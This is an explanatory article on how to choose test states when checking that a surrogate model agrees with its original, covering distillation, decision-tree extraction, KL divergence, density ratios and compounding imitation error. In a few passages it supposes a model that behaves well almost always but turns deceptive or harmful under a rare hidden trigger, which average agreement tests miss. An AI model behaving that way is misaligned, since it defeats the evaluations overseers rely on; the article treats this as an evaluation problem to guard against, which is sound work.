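# Which States to Test When Checking That a Surrogate Agrees with Its Original Model

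## What surrogates, states and agreement are

A surrogate is a simpler model built to behave like a more complex one, called the original model, in order to explain it, predict it or replace it with something that takes less compute. In distillation, where a surrogate is trained on the outputs or output probabilities of the original, researchers call the original the teacher and the surrogate the student. What people learn from the surrogate applies to the original only to the extent that the two respond alike. The usual check is to give both the same inputs and count how often their answers match. The count depends on which inputs are used, because two models can match on nearly every ordinary input and differ on every input of some rare kind. This matters for AI safety, where a common worry is that a model behaves well almost always but becomes deceptive or harmful in a few unusual situations.

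### Three surrogates

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted a game player whose behaviour they could check mathematically. They started with a neural network that plays the Atari game Pong and averaged a perfect 21 points over 50 games. Their algorithm, VIPER, copied it into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about numbers such as the height of the ball. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each. The network played the first round, and the newest tree played each later one. VIPER recorded the move the network would have made in every situation that came up, then fitted a new tree to all the data collected so far, giving more weight to situations where a wrong move would lower the score a lot. The final tree had 769 nodes and also scored 21.

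*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case, in which a language model with 4 billion parameters was distilled into one with 1.7 billion. The small model writes its own solutions to mathematics problems, and training moves its probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) towards those of the large model. Even before this training, the two models gave the highest probability to the same next token at about 86% of 5.24 million positions in the small model's text. Yet the small model solved only 28.4% of the problems, while the large one solved 76.9%. To test how much the other 14% of positions mattered, the researchers let the large model choose a single token where the two disagreed, then had the small model continue. Doing this at roughly nine in ten of the disagreements raised accuracy to 74.5%, so a small minority of positions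 accounted for nearly the whole gap. Distillation removed about 35.5% of the original disagreements but created new ones, equal to 12.9% of the original number, at positions where the models had agreed.

A surrogate can also be a simplified version of a network's own internals. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a "replacement model", which swaps some of a language model's layers for a sparse set of features that people can interpret. For an 18-layer model, their largest replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The figure is low partly because they kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a much smaller model, on prompts chosen for a study of agent memory. We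 can't tell from these percentages which replacement is more faithful, because the models and prompts differ. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified only the vectors used to determine which earlier tokens a small network attends to, then checked whether its predictions stayed the same.

### States, rollouts and query distributions

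A state is whatever a model responds to at one step. In Pong, it is the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's motion. For a language model, it is the prompt plus the text so far. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) writes this as s_t = (x, a_<t), where x is the problem and a_<t is the tokens already written. An agent that uses tools has a larger state because it also responds to what the tools return and to its visible memory (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

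A rollout is the sequence of states a model reaches when it acts, or writes, step after step on its own output. Bastani and colleagues give the formula for where rollouts lead. All probability begins on the starting state, and at each later step t

d_t(s) = Σ P(s′, π(s′), s) · d_{t−1}(s′), summed over all previous states s′.

Here π(s′) is the move the model makes in state s′, and P is the chance that this move leads to s. Averaging d_t over all the steps gives the share of time the model spends in each state. The formula depends on π, so a surrogate that makes even one different move will generally visit different states from then on.

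Very small numerical differences can change the text a model produces. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same language models in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the most likely token, and got different text on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. One changed token often changed everything after it. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested a single model that processed four tokens at once instead of one, a change that affects only rounding. Of 150 outputs, 32% had diverged from the reference text by token 64 and 60% by token 128.

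Researchers can suppress this drift by feeding one model's text to the other, a procedure called teacher forcing. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), an original model answered 15 prompts, and a compressed copy read those answers and predicted each next token. The copy matched the original on 6,407 of 6,531 tokens, or 98.1%. Even with agreement this high, most of the texts the copy writes on its own could differ from the original's, because the 124 mismatches average about eight per answer, and at any of them the copy would have continued with a different token. If mismatches fell independently at this rate, the copy would reproduce the first 100 tokens of an answer with probability 0.981^100, or about 15%. Mismatches probably cluster in some answers, so the real figure may be higher.

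A comparison of the two models needs a stated query distribution, which is the probability of drawing each state for testing. The states might come from the original's rollouts, the surrogate's rollouts, or a fixed collection of inputs. The distribution of the surrogate's rollouts changes as it trains. In *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), 99.15% of the text prefixes sampled from a student at the start had become less likely after 40 training steps.

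The disagreement rate is the share of states, under a stated query distribution, on which the two models respond differently. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines fidelity, the usual technical word for agreement with the original, as a probability under a named distribution. In that paper, "functionally equivalent" applies only to models that agree on every possible input. A single state on which the two respond differently, called a counterexample, disproves equivalence but does not show how common such states are. Bastani and colleagues used an automated solver to find such a failure in a simplified Pong. A 31-node tree copied from a network played perfectly in test games, but its paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen, a fault the network did not have.

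### Measures of agreement

There are several ways to score a single state. One is to compare the probabilities that the original and the surrogate give to "yes" on a yes-or-no question.

| Measure | Original 0.90, surrogate 0.60 | Original 0.51, surrogate 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Same top answer | Yes | No |
| Squared difference | (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.09 | (0.51 − 0.49)² = 0.0004 |
| KL divergence | 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.40) ≈ 0.226 | 0.51 ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.51) ≈ 0.0008 |

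KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs is from another, and is zero when they are equal. Averaging any row over many states gives an overall score. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses the average top-answer match and average KL divergence, while *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) uses the squared difference. The two columns show how the measures can conflict. In the left column, the models choose the same answer with very different confidence, and in the right, they choose different answers with almost the same probabilities.

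The direction of KL divergence matters too. The table uses the forward direction, which averages over the original's probabilities; averaging over the surrogate's gives 0.311 instead of 0.226. Suppose the original takes some harmful action with probability 1% and the surrogate with probability one in a million. The top answers match and the squared difference is only 0.0001. Forward KL is about 0.082 and reverse KL about 0.010, so the forward direction is much more sensitive to behaviour the surrogate has lost. If the surrogate gave the action zero probability, forward KL would be infinite.

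These conflicts occur in practice. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, scored 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models by teacher forcing. She then compared pairs of copies that were measured on different models and texts and whose rates of changed top answers differed by at least 10%. In 11% of those comparisons, KL divergence gave the better score to the copy that had changed more answers. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.30 in the table's left column), did so in 1%. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, trained two students of one teacher by different methods. One student matched the teacher's top token slightly more often, 94.25% against 93.82%, but had a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, from the teacher. When a surrogate simplifies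 the model's internals, one must also choose whether it should reproduce a layer's internal values or the final output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a pruned set of the network's own neurons, with a small trained correction, did better than learned features on output KL but worse on the internal values.

These scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, but part of any score may reflect both models being right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, although neither was trained to copy it.

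A disagreement rate also doesn't measure how much reward a surrogate loses by disagreeing. Bastani and colleagues construct a game played on a row of positions. The best player walks left, steps down at one particular position and collects a reward of T, the number of steps in the game. A surrogate that always walks left differs from the best player only at that position but earns nothing, while one that always walks right makes the wrong move almost everywhere it goes but earns within one point of the maximum.

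### How an average hides a region

Divide the states into regions that do not overlap. For any measure averaged over states, the overall disagreement is then the average of the regional disagreements, weighted by each region's probability under the query distribution:

D = p(A)·D(A) + p(B)·D(B) + p(C)·D(C) + …

Burger shows this in an experiment with simple surrogates, each fitted to explain a neural classifier around one chosen input. Of the test points scattered around that input, only 4.3% fell close to it, while 17.4% were at a middle distance and 78.3% were further out. Mean squared differences in the three zones were 0.1094, 0.0838 and 0.0437. Weighting these by each zone's share of the points gives 0.0535, which matches the measured overall value of 0.0536 up to rounding. The mean squared difference near the input the surrogates were meant to explain was thus about twice the overall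 value.

Far larger failures can go unnoticed in rarer regions. In the following invented example, region C might contain the inputs with a trigger, a rare feature that makes the original behave in a way it otherwise does not.

| Region | Probability | Disagreement rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0990% |
| B | 0.99% | 5% | 0.0495% |
| C | 0.01% | 100% | 0.0100% |
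| All states | 100% | | 0.1585% |

Overall agreement is 99.84%, yet the surrogate is wrong on every state in C. Region C accounts for only about a sixteenth of the total disagreement, less than the scattered errors in A. Fixing every error in C would raise the score from 99.84% to 99.85%, a change few evaluators would notice. A random test of 1,000 states would most likely contain no state from C.

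If the same two models are run on other states, half from C and half from A, the disagreement rate becomes 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 50%, even though neither model has changed. States in C are now 5,000 times as likely as they were in the test. This factor is called the density ratio, and when it is this large, the earlier 99.84% agreement guarantees nothing about the new rate.

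## Matching the test states to the claim being made

Before choosing test states, an evaluator should write down the exact claim the surrogate has to support. Suppose a company uses a large language model to answer customers' emails and trains a small one to imitate it. The company might claim that the small model can take over the job, or that it shows how the large model usually answers. It might also claim that the small model explains why the large one refused a particular refund, or that because the small model never gives out another customer's account details, the large one never does either. These claims concern different states, so a test that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

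| Claim | States to test |
|---|---|
| The surrogate can replace the original | Those the surrogate reaches when it acts on its own |
| The surrogate describes what the original usually does | Those the original meets in use, as often as it meets them |
| The surrogate explains one decision | Those near the input that led to the decision |
| The surrogate shows that the original never does something | Every state the original can reach, however rare |

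### Replacing the original or describing it

A small model that replaces a large one has to continue its own emails. If it opens a reply by telling the customer that the refund has gone through, every later sentence responds to that opening, which the large model might never have written. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) gives this reason for training a student on its own text: in use, the student conditions on its own earlier choices, which are missing from the reference answers. Likewise, testing agreement only on the large model's emails misses the situations that the small model creates by its own mistakes. This is why the VIPER algorithm collected states from games played by its newest tree.

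The states should also come from the final version of the surrogate. *Teaching a Moving Student* kept a set of prefixes that the student wrote before training and returned to them as training went on. The mean KL divergence between student and teacher on these prefixes fell from 0.774 to 0.448 after 40 steps, but by then nearly every prefix had become less likely under the student. An evaluator who reused the old prefixes would see improvement on states that the student was becoming less likely to reach.

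To describe the original's usual behaviour, an evaluator should instead sample the emails that the large model actually receives, in their natural proportions. This directly estimates how often the two models answer alike in ordinary use, which is what the claim is about. Adding extra unusual emails would bias the estimate. Where the small model would drift if it worked alone doesn't matter for this claim. The evaluator does have to say whose use they mean. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on California house prices, using only homes from the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. Within that range, the surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. Among the lowest-income tenth of homes, it accounted for 29%, so it describes the network much less well for users who ask about those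 homes.

The replacement and descriptive claims can require different test states, because the original may behave differently on the surrogate's states. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, had a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish competition mathematics solutions that its student had begun. The teacher solved 60.99% of the problems when it started afresh, 28.91% when it continued from the first half of the student's solution, and 22.36% when it continued from the first 90%. The student alone solved 12.49%. A second teacher, with 7 billion parameters, fell less, from 46.63% to 37.08% and 36.51%. The researchers did not test the teachers on their own half-finished solutions, so they could not separate the effect of the student's text from that of a long context. But a model continuing its own partial solutions should on average succeed about as often as when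 it starts afresh, since it writes every solution by continuing its own text, so the student's text probably explains most of the fall. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, found the same pattern with another pair of models, which solved 85.8% and 73.8% of a set of mathematics problems on their own. The teacher did worse the more of the student's solution it had to continue, and the student did better the more of the teacher's solution it received.

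So an evaluator who tests a replacement on its own states may be comparing it with an original that handles those states poorly. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by training the teacher to recover from the student's half-finished solutions. The 4-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy from the halfway point rose to 49.88%, and students distilled from it averaged 35.30% instead of 31.52%. However, the teacher's accuracy when starting afresh fell by 6.6 points. This tradeoff suits a company that wants a better replacement, but not one that wants to describe the teacher it already uses, because the student now imitates a different model.

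### Explaining one decision

When the question is why the large model refused one refund, the relevant states are small variations on that email, such as the same request with a different date or with one sentence removed. States far away have little bearing on the answer. Staying close also helps because a simple surrogate can often match a complicated model in a small region when it could not match it everywhere. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, which is the part of the input space it has to explain.

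A smaller test region makes a high score easier to get, so the evaluator should fix the region's size before seeing the results. A region that is too large can also inflate the score. In Burger's experiment, errors close to the inputs being explained were larger than the overall score suggested.

Even with the size fixed, the evaluator has to decide which nearby inputs count. Changing the refund amount in an email without changing the order total might produce a request that no customer would send. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a dispute over this in a related method, which divides a prediction among the input features. One group recommends varying features independently, since correlations between features should not count as causes. Another objects that this tests the model on inputs that never occur in real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues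 that the choice should depend on the application, which seems right. Someone debugging the refund model may want to know what it computes on any input, while a customer wants to know what would have changed the decision in a request they could have made.

### Showing that the original never does something

A single exception refutes the claim that the large model never gives out account details, so the test states should include every state that customers or attackers could lead it to. A good average over ordinary emails isn't enough, because the forbidden behaviour might occur only in a region like C in the earlier three-region example, which barely affected the average. Fitting a surrogate to test this claim can also conflict with fitting it to test the descriptive one, because a small surrogate can't fit everything and training on ordinary emails gives far more weight to common states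 than to rare ones.

The claim is also less demanding because only one kind of disagreement can make it false. The argument assumes that the surrogate never gives out account details and that it would do so wherever the original would. The second premise fails only on states where the original gives out the details and the surrogate does not. Differences in wording are harmless, and a surrogate that gives out details where the original does not can cause a false alarm but not false reassurance.

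For some networks, researchers can prove that two models' outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this approach to transfer a guarantee from a pruned network, one with some of its parameters removed, to the original. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If every score differs by at most τ between the two networks, the margin differs by at most 2τ, since one score may fall by τ while the other rises by τ. Suppose the pruned network's margin is at least 5 throughout a region and τ is 2. Then the original's margin is at least 5 − 4 = 1, so it classifies every input in the region correctly. The bound τ must hold at every input in the region, because an average difference of 2 would allow a much larger difference,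 and a wrong answer, at some of them.

Proofs of this kind are hard to get for large regions. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two networks of a common type always choose the same class in a region is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Earlier guarantees covered only small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. Teuber and colleagues covered larger regions by proving a weaker property that takes into account how confident a network is in its classification.

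The proof may also concern a different model from the one in use. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a circuit (a small part of a language model) that decides whether a piece of text needs a single or double closing quotation mark. He proved that the circuit made the same choice as a simple symbolic program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. He writes that "the domain is part of the claim", and he kept a counterexample from outside the list to show where the guarantee stops. To make the proof feasible, he had removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced attention heads with short programs and retrained the parameters that read out their results. The proof therefore covers the rebuilt model, and extending it to the unmodified one would require showing separately that the two agree.

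### Carrying agreement from one distribution to another

Evaluators often have test results from one distribution, p, and want to make a claim about another, q. Let d(s) be 1 if the two models differ on state s and 0 if they match. The disagreement rate under q is then

D_q = Σ q(s)·d(s) = Σ [q(s)/p(s)]·p(s)·d(s).

The factor q(s)/p(s) is the density ratio. Replacing it everywhere by its largest value, R, can only increase the sum, so

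D_q ≤ R·Σ p(s)·d(s) = R·D_p.

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves this inequality in one line for the probability of any event, including a disagreement between two models. The bound is useful when the distributions are similar. For example, if the models differ on 0.1585% of states under p, and no state is more than twice as likely under q as under p, they differ on at most 0.317% under q.

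In the three-region example, though, the ratio in region C was 5,000, so the bound is 5,000 × 0.1585%, or 792.5%. This is uninformative because no disagreement rate can exceed 100%. To guarantee a rate below 1% under q, the evaluator would have needed a rate below 0.0002% under p, or fewer than two disagreements per million states. No tighter bound is possible from R and D_p alone. If the surrogate had disagreed with the original everywhere in region C and nowhere else, D_p would have been 0.01% and D_q exactly 5,000 times that, or 50%. An evaluator who knew about region C could assume complete disagreement there and show that D_q is at most about 50.1%, but this would not show that the two models agree in C.

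*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* also gives softer versions of the bound, which use an average ratio in place of the largest one. One of them is

D_q ≤ √(M·D_p),

where M is the average density ratio over states drawn from q. This helps when very large ratios are confined to states that remain rare under q. If states with a ratio of 5,000 made up only five in a million draws from q, and the two distributions were otherwise almost the same, M would be about 1.025 and the bound about 4%. In the three-region example, where half of all draws from q come from region C, M is about 2,500 and the bound is 199%, which is again no help. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses an averaged ratio in a similar way. There it limits how much a reward model's error, small on its own training data, can grow when a language model trained against it moves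 into regions that were rare in those data.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the largest ratio a concentrability coefficient. It is always at least 1, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and it can become very large when models act over many steps. For example, a task with 20 yes-or-no choices in a row can end in 2²⁰, or about a million, different ways. Whatever distribution the evaluator tests on, at least one ending has a probability of no more than about one in a million, and a surrogate that always reaches that ending has a ratio of at least about a million. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that in the worst case the coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever data distribution the researcher chooses. The coefficient may be much smaller in real tasks,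 but the worst case is a good reason to test a replacement on its own rollouts instead of extrapolating from the original's.

The bound fails when q includes states to which p gives no probability, because the ratio there is infinite. The models can agree on every state under p and still differ on all of those states. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) points out that training on one distribution may be useless for another that does not overlap with it, so theorems in this area usually assume a bounded ratio. A company that removed every email with an attachment before testing would have this problem, and so would anyone who tested on a fixed list of prompts and then made a claim about prompts outside it. Hidden triggers add a further difficulty, because an evaluator who doesn't know what the trigger is can't say how likely it was under p, and so can't calculate the ratio.

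### What has to agree

The claim also determines which features of the two models' behaviour should match. A surrogate meant to replace the original has to do the job well, and it can fail to do so even when it agrees closely with the original. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate that accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, but the surrogate accounted for only 67%, less than the 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. In his housing experiment, the surrogate agreed with the network about equally well on middle-income and high-income homes, but it predicted actual prices less accurately than the network for the middle-income homes and more accurately for the high-income ones.

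An explanation should identify what the original model's answer depended on. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that give similar answers also rely on the same parts of the input. The researchers wanted to know when studying an open model, whose internals can be inspected, can help explain a closed one. They compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families (55 pairs), mainly on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for "true" to its probability for "false". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, making 27,516 deletions, and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They measured prediction agreement as the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, and attribution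 agreement as the squared correlation between the changes caused by the deletions.

Median prediction agreement was 0.718 and median attribution agreement was 0.451, which suggests that models often give the same answer for different reasons. But much of the prediction score comes from both models answering correctly. Most of the models give positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false", so pooling the questions produces two clusters. These give a high correlation even if the models' confidence is unrelated within each cluster. Between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction agreement was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 over those whose answer was "true" and 0.35 over those whose answer was "false". Deletions largely avoid this problem because each one compares a model with itself on the same question.

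| Questions | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the last two rows the order reverses, partly because selecting questions on which both models lean the same way narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers a correlation. So the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 does not measure how often models are right for different reasons. Attribution agreement is still well short of complete, and random noise explains little of the shortfall, since the variation between repeated runs of the same models would have allowed a score of at least 0.913. Some of the agreement may have little to do with what the passages say, because the median was still 0.175 when the researchers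 shuffled one model's scores among deletions of the same kind, on questions where the models had given the same answer. With deletions of single words instead of sentences, attribution agreement fell to 0.168.

If the claim is about how the original would respond to new instructions, the evaluator should change the instructions and check whether both models shift in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues tried this on 400 problems about whether one statement follows from another. Under a shared set of improved instructions, the squared correlation between the log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was 0.839, but the squared correlation between the shifts caused by those instructions was 0.000. This was the lowest of several results for that pair, though none of the others exceeded 0.1.

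These averages also cover very different kinds of question. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's answer rested most heavily on one sentence, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question scored 63% on that same third. Qwen was least useful for explaining errors that it did not share. The researchers looked at six closed or remotely hosted models, again on the questions where Qwen relied most on one sentence. When one of these models was wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two relied on the same sentence 66% to 80% of the time, compared with 40% to 49% when Qwen answered correctly.

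## Testing on the states the original model visits

In the simplest agreement test, an evaluator collects rollouts of the original model, recording each state and the choice the original made there. They fit the surrogate to some of the rollouts, then count how often it makes the same choices as the original in the held-out rollouts. Researchers call the fitting step behaviour cloning. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the original's choices as the correct answers.

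The test takes little computation because the recordings already contain the original's answers. The evaluator should hold back whole rollouts rather than single steps, because neighbouring steps look alike. A surrogate trained on steps 41 and 43 of a Pong rally, for example, has already seen states almost identical to step 42. Exact matching also understates agreement when the original chooses at random. If the original picks between two replies with equal probability, a perfect copy that also picks at random will match it only half the time. In that case, the evaluator can use logarithmic loss instead, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gave to the recorded choice.

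Because the held-back states come from the original model's own runs, a good score supports the claim that the surrogate describes how the original usually behaves, but not that it can replace the original. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success when a robot acts on its own, because success depends on whether the recordings it learned from cover the states it encounters.

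### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the surrogate's extra loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a version in which each of T steps has a loss between 0 and 1, and the surrogate differs from the original on a share e of the states the original visits. The surrogate's total loss can then exceed the original's by up to T²e. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, outline the reasoning, which is easiest to follow when the original always makes the same choice in the same state.

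1. Let e₁ be the surrogate's error rate on the states that the original reaches at step 1, e₂ the rate at step 2, and so on. Their average is e.
2. Until its first mistake, the surrogate makes the same choices as the original and so passes through the same states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t.
3. After that mistake, it may be in a state unlike any in the recordings, where the measured error rates no longer apply. At worst it loses that step and all later ones, which makes T − t + 1 steps.
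4. Multiplying each chance by its cost and adding up gives

extra cost ≤ T·e₁ + (T − 1)·e₂ + … + 1·e_T ≤ T·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T·(T·e) = T²e.

One factor of T comes from the number of opportunities to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

Suppose that e = 0.001 at every step, T = 100, and any mistake spoils all the remaining steps. The surrogate then leaves the original's path in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of rollouts. The chance that it has left by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an expected 4.9 spoiled steps. That is close to T²e/2 = 5, because a mistake is about equally likely to come early or late and so spoils about half the rollout on average.

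| Steps (T) | Chance of leaving the path | Expected spoiled steps | T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 1,000 |

The agreement score is 99.9% in every row. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the expected loss by almost 90. At 1,000 steps the bound is no longer informative, since a rollout can't lose more steps than it has.

The loss also depends on when the mistakes happen. A surrogate that errs only at the first step, in 10% of rollouts, has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, but it can lose 10 steps on average, the full T²e. If it errs equally often but only at the last step, it loses an average of 0.1 steps. An evaluator can distinguish these cases using the same rollouts by reporting the error rate for each step. But the evaluator can't tell from the held-back rollouts whether the surrogate would recover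 after a mistake, because they contain only the original's path.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Tested with the correct previous item, it has error rate e. Running on its own predictions, it makes an expected

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)]/(4e) + 1/2

mistakes, or about 4.7 for the same values of e and T. This formula fits a task such as continuing the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, where one slip reverses every later answer until another slip reverses them back. Although a second mistake repairs the first, the total is almost as high as before, because second mistakes are rare.

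Such examples prove that a surrogate with a given error rate can lose this much, but training might never produce that surrogate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning loses nothing on Ross and Bagnell's example once trained on a single rollout. They also prove that for any training method there is some task, with S possible states, on which learning from n rollouts leaves an expected loss of at least on the order of S·T²/n. This holds even if the learner can query the original model while acting.

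### When longer rollouts cost nothing extra

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the dependence on T altogether. Their result applies under these conditions:

- The candidates from which training selects the surrogate include an exact copy of the original.
- Training minimises logarithmic loss on n independent, complete rollouts of the original.
- The total reward for a rollout never exceeds some fixed amount R, however many steps it has. A mathematics problem marked right or wrong is an example.
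- The number of candidates, B, does not grow with the number of steps. This is plausible when a single network makes the choice at every step.

If the original always makes the same choice in the same state, the surrogate's expected loss is then at most of the order of R·ln(B)/n, which does not contain T (restated in Li and Zhang, 2024, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*). If the original chooses at random, the bound shrinks more slowly, as R·√(ln(B)/n). In experiments, too, the loss did not grow with the length of the rollouts, and on Atari games it fell slightly.

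The older analysis combines an error rate per step with the damage each error could do, whereas the newer one compares whole rollouts. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. Minimising the summed logarithmic loss therefore selects the candidate that gives the recorded rollouts, as wholes, the highest probability. Statisticians have long known how fast this kind of estimate improves with more data. They measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible rollouts, where P and Q are the probabilities that the two models give to each. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound on this distance as 2·ln(B/δ)/n, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

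With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded rollouts and δ = 0.05, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance is 2·ln(20,000,000)/10,000, or about 0.0034. When the original is deterministic, the chance that the surrogate ever departs from the original's choices during a rollout is no larger than this distance. The surrogate therefore departs in at most 0.34% of rollouts, regardless of their length.

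This does not contradict the T²e bound, which keeps e fixed as T grows. With a fixed number of rollouts, longer rollouts supply more training examples, and under these conditions the error per step falls as 1/T. If the chance of leaving the path is 0.34%, the error rate per step is about 0.0034% over 100 steps and 0.00034% over 1,000.

The remaining differences between the results come from their conditions on reward and on the number of candidates. If every step can earn up to 1, then R is T and the loss can again grow with length, but in proportion to T instead of T². *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) compares the two rates, T·ln(B)/n and the older T²/n. Rajaraman and colleagues obtained T² because they let the model make an unrelated choice for every state at every step. With A actions, there are A^(S·T) candidates, so ln(B) is S·T·ln(A), and multiplying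 this by R = T gives a loss that grows with T².

Evaluators can measure the share of held-back rollouts in which the surrogate matches a deterministic original at every step, rather than the share of individual steps that match. In the example with e = 0.001 and T = 100, the share of complete matches would be 90.5%. Acting alone from the same kinds of starting state, the surrogate would diverge from the original in 9.5% of rollouts, so on a pass-or-fail task its success rate would be at most 9.5 percentage points below the original's. This guarantee about the surrogate acting alone requires testing only on states from the original's rollouts. It becomes weak when complete matches are rare, as they can be in long texts even when 98% of tokens match.

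### Where the conditions fail

A surrogate is simpler than its original by design, so the candidates will rarely include an exact copy. Rohatgi and colleagues found that in this case the error can again grow with the rollout length T. They construct problems in which some candidate is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the original, but training with logarithmic loss selects one whose squared distance is on the order of ε²·T, up to the maximum possible. In an extreme case, a candidate might copy the original perfectly in 99.9% of rollouts but give zero probability to what it does in the rest. A single recording of the rare behaviour makes that candidate's loss infinite, so training will instead select one that is slightly wrong everywhere, and its errors compound.

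Changing the training objective helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including those used by methods that query the original model during training, can increase the error by a factor of order T. A different estimator avoids this problem in principle, but it requires too much computation to use in practice.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, tried to avoid this limit for small surrogates. Their method assumes only that the surrogate can represent how much reward would follow from each action if the original took over afterwards, not that it can represent the original's choices. In simulated control tasks, they copied a network 64 units wide into narrower ones. Their method kept more of the original's performance than behaviour cloning did, with the largest gains at the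 smallest sizes. But it requires querying the original on states that the surrogate has reached. They prove that under the same assumption, no method that uses only recorded rollouts can do as well in general.

Noise in the original causes a separate problem when the aim is to copy what it would do without errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model an original that follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise makes a random error. They prove that the number of recorded rollouts needed can grow as (1 − η)^(−T), where T is the number of steps. With η = 0.2 and 31 steps, only 0.8³¹, or about one rollout in a thousand, contains no error. They tested this on a small language model that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out its working. With clean recordings, behaviour cloning learned faster than the alternatives. When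 each token had a 20% chance of starting an error that ruined the rest, behaviour cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the original. A method that queried the same noisy original on the surrogate's own states reached perfect accuracy. The problem does not arise when the aim is to describe the original as it is, because the surrogate should then reproduce the errors too.

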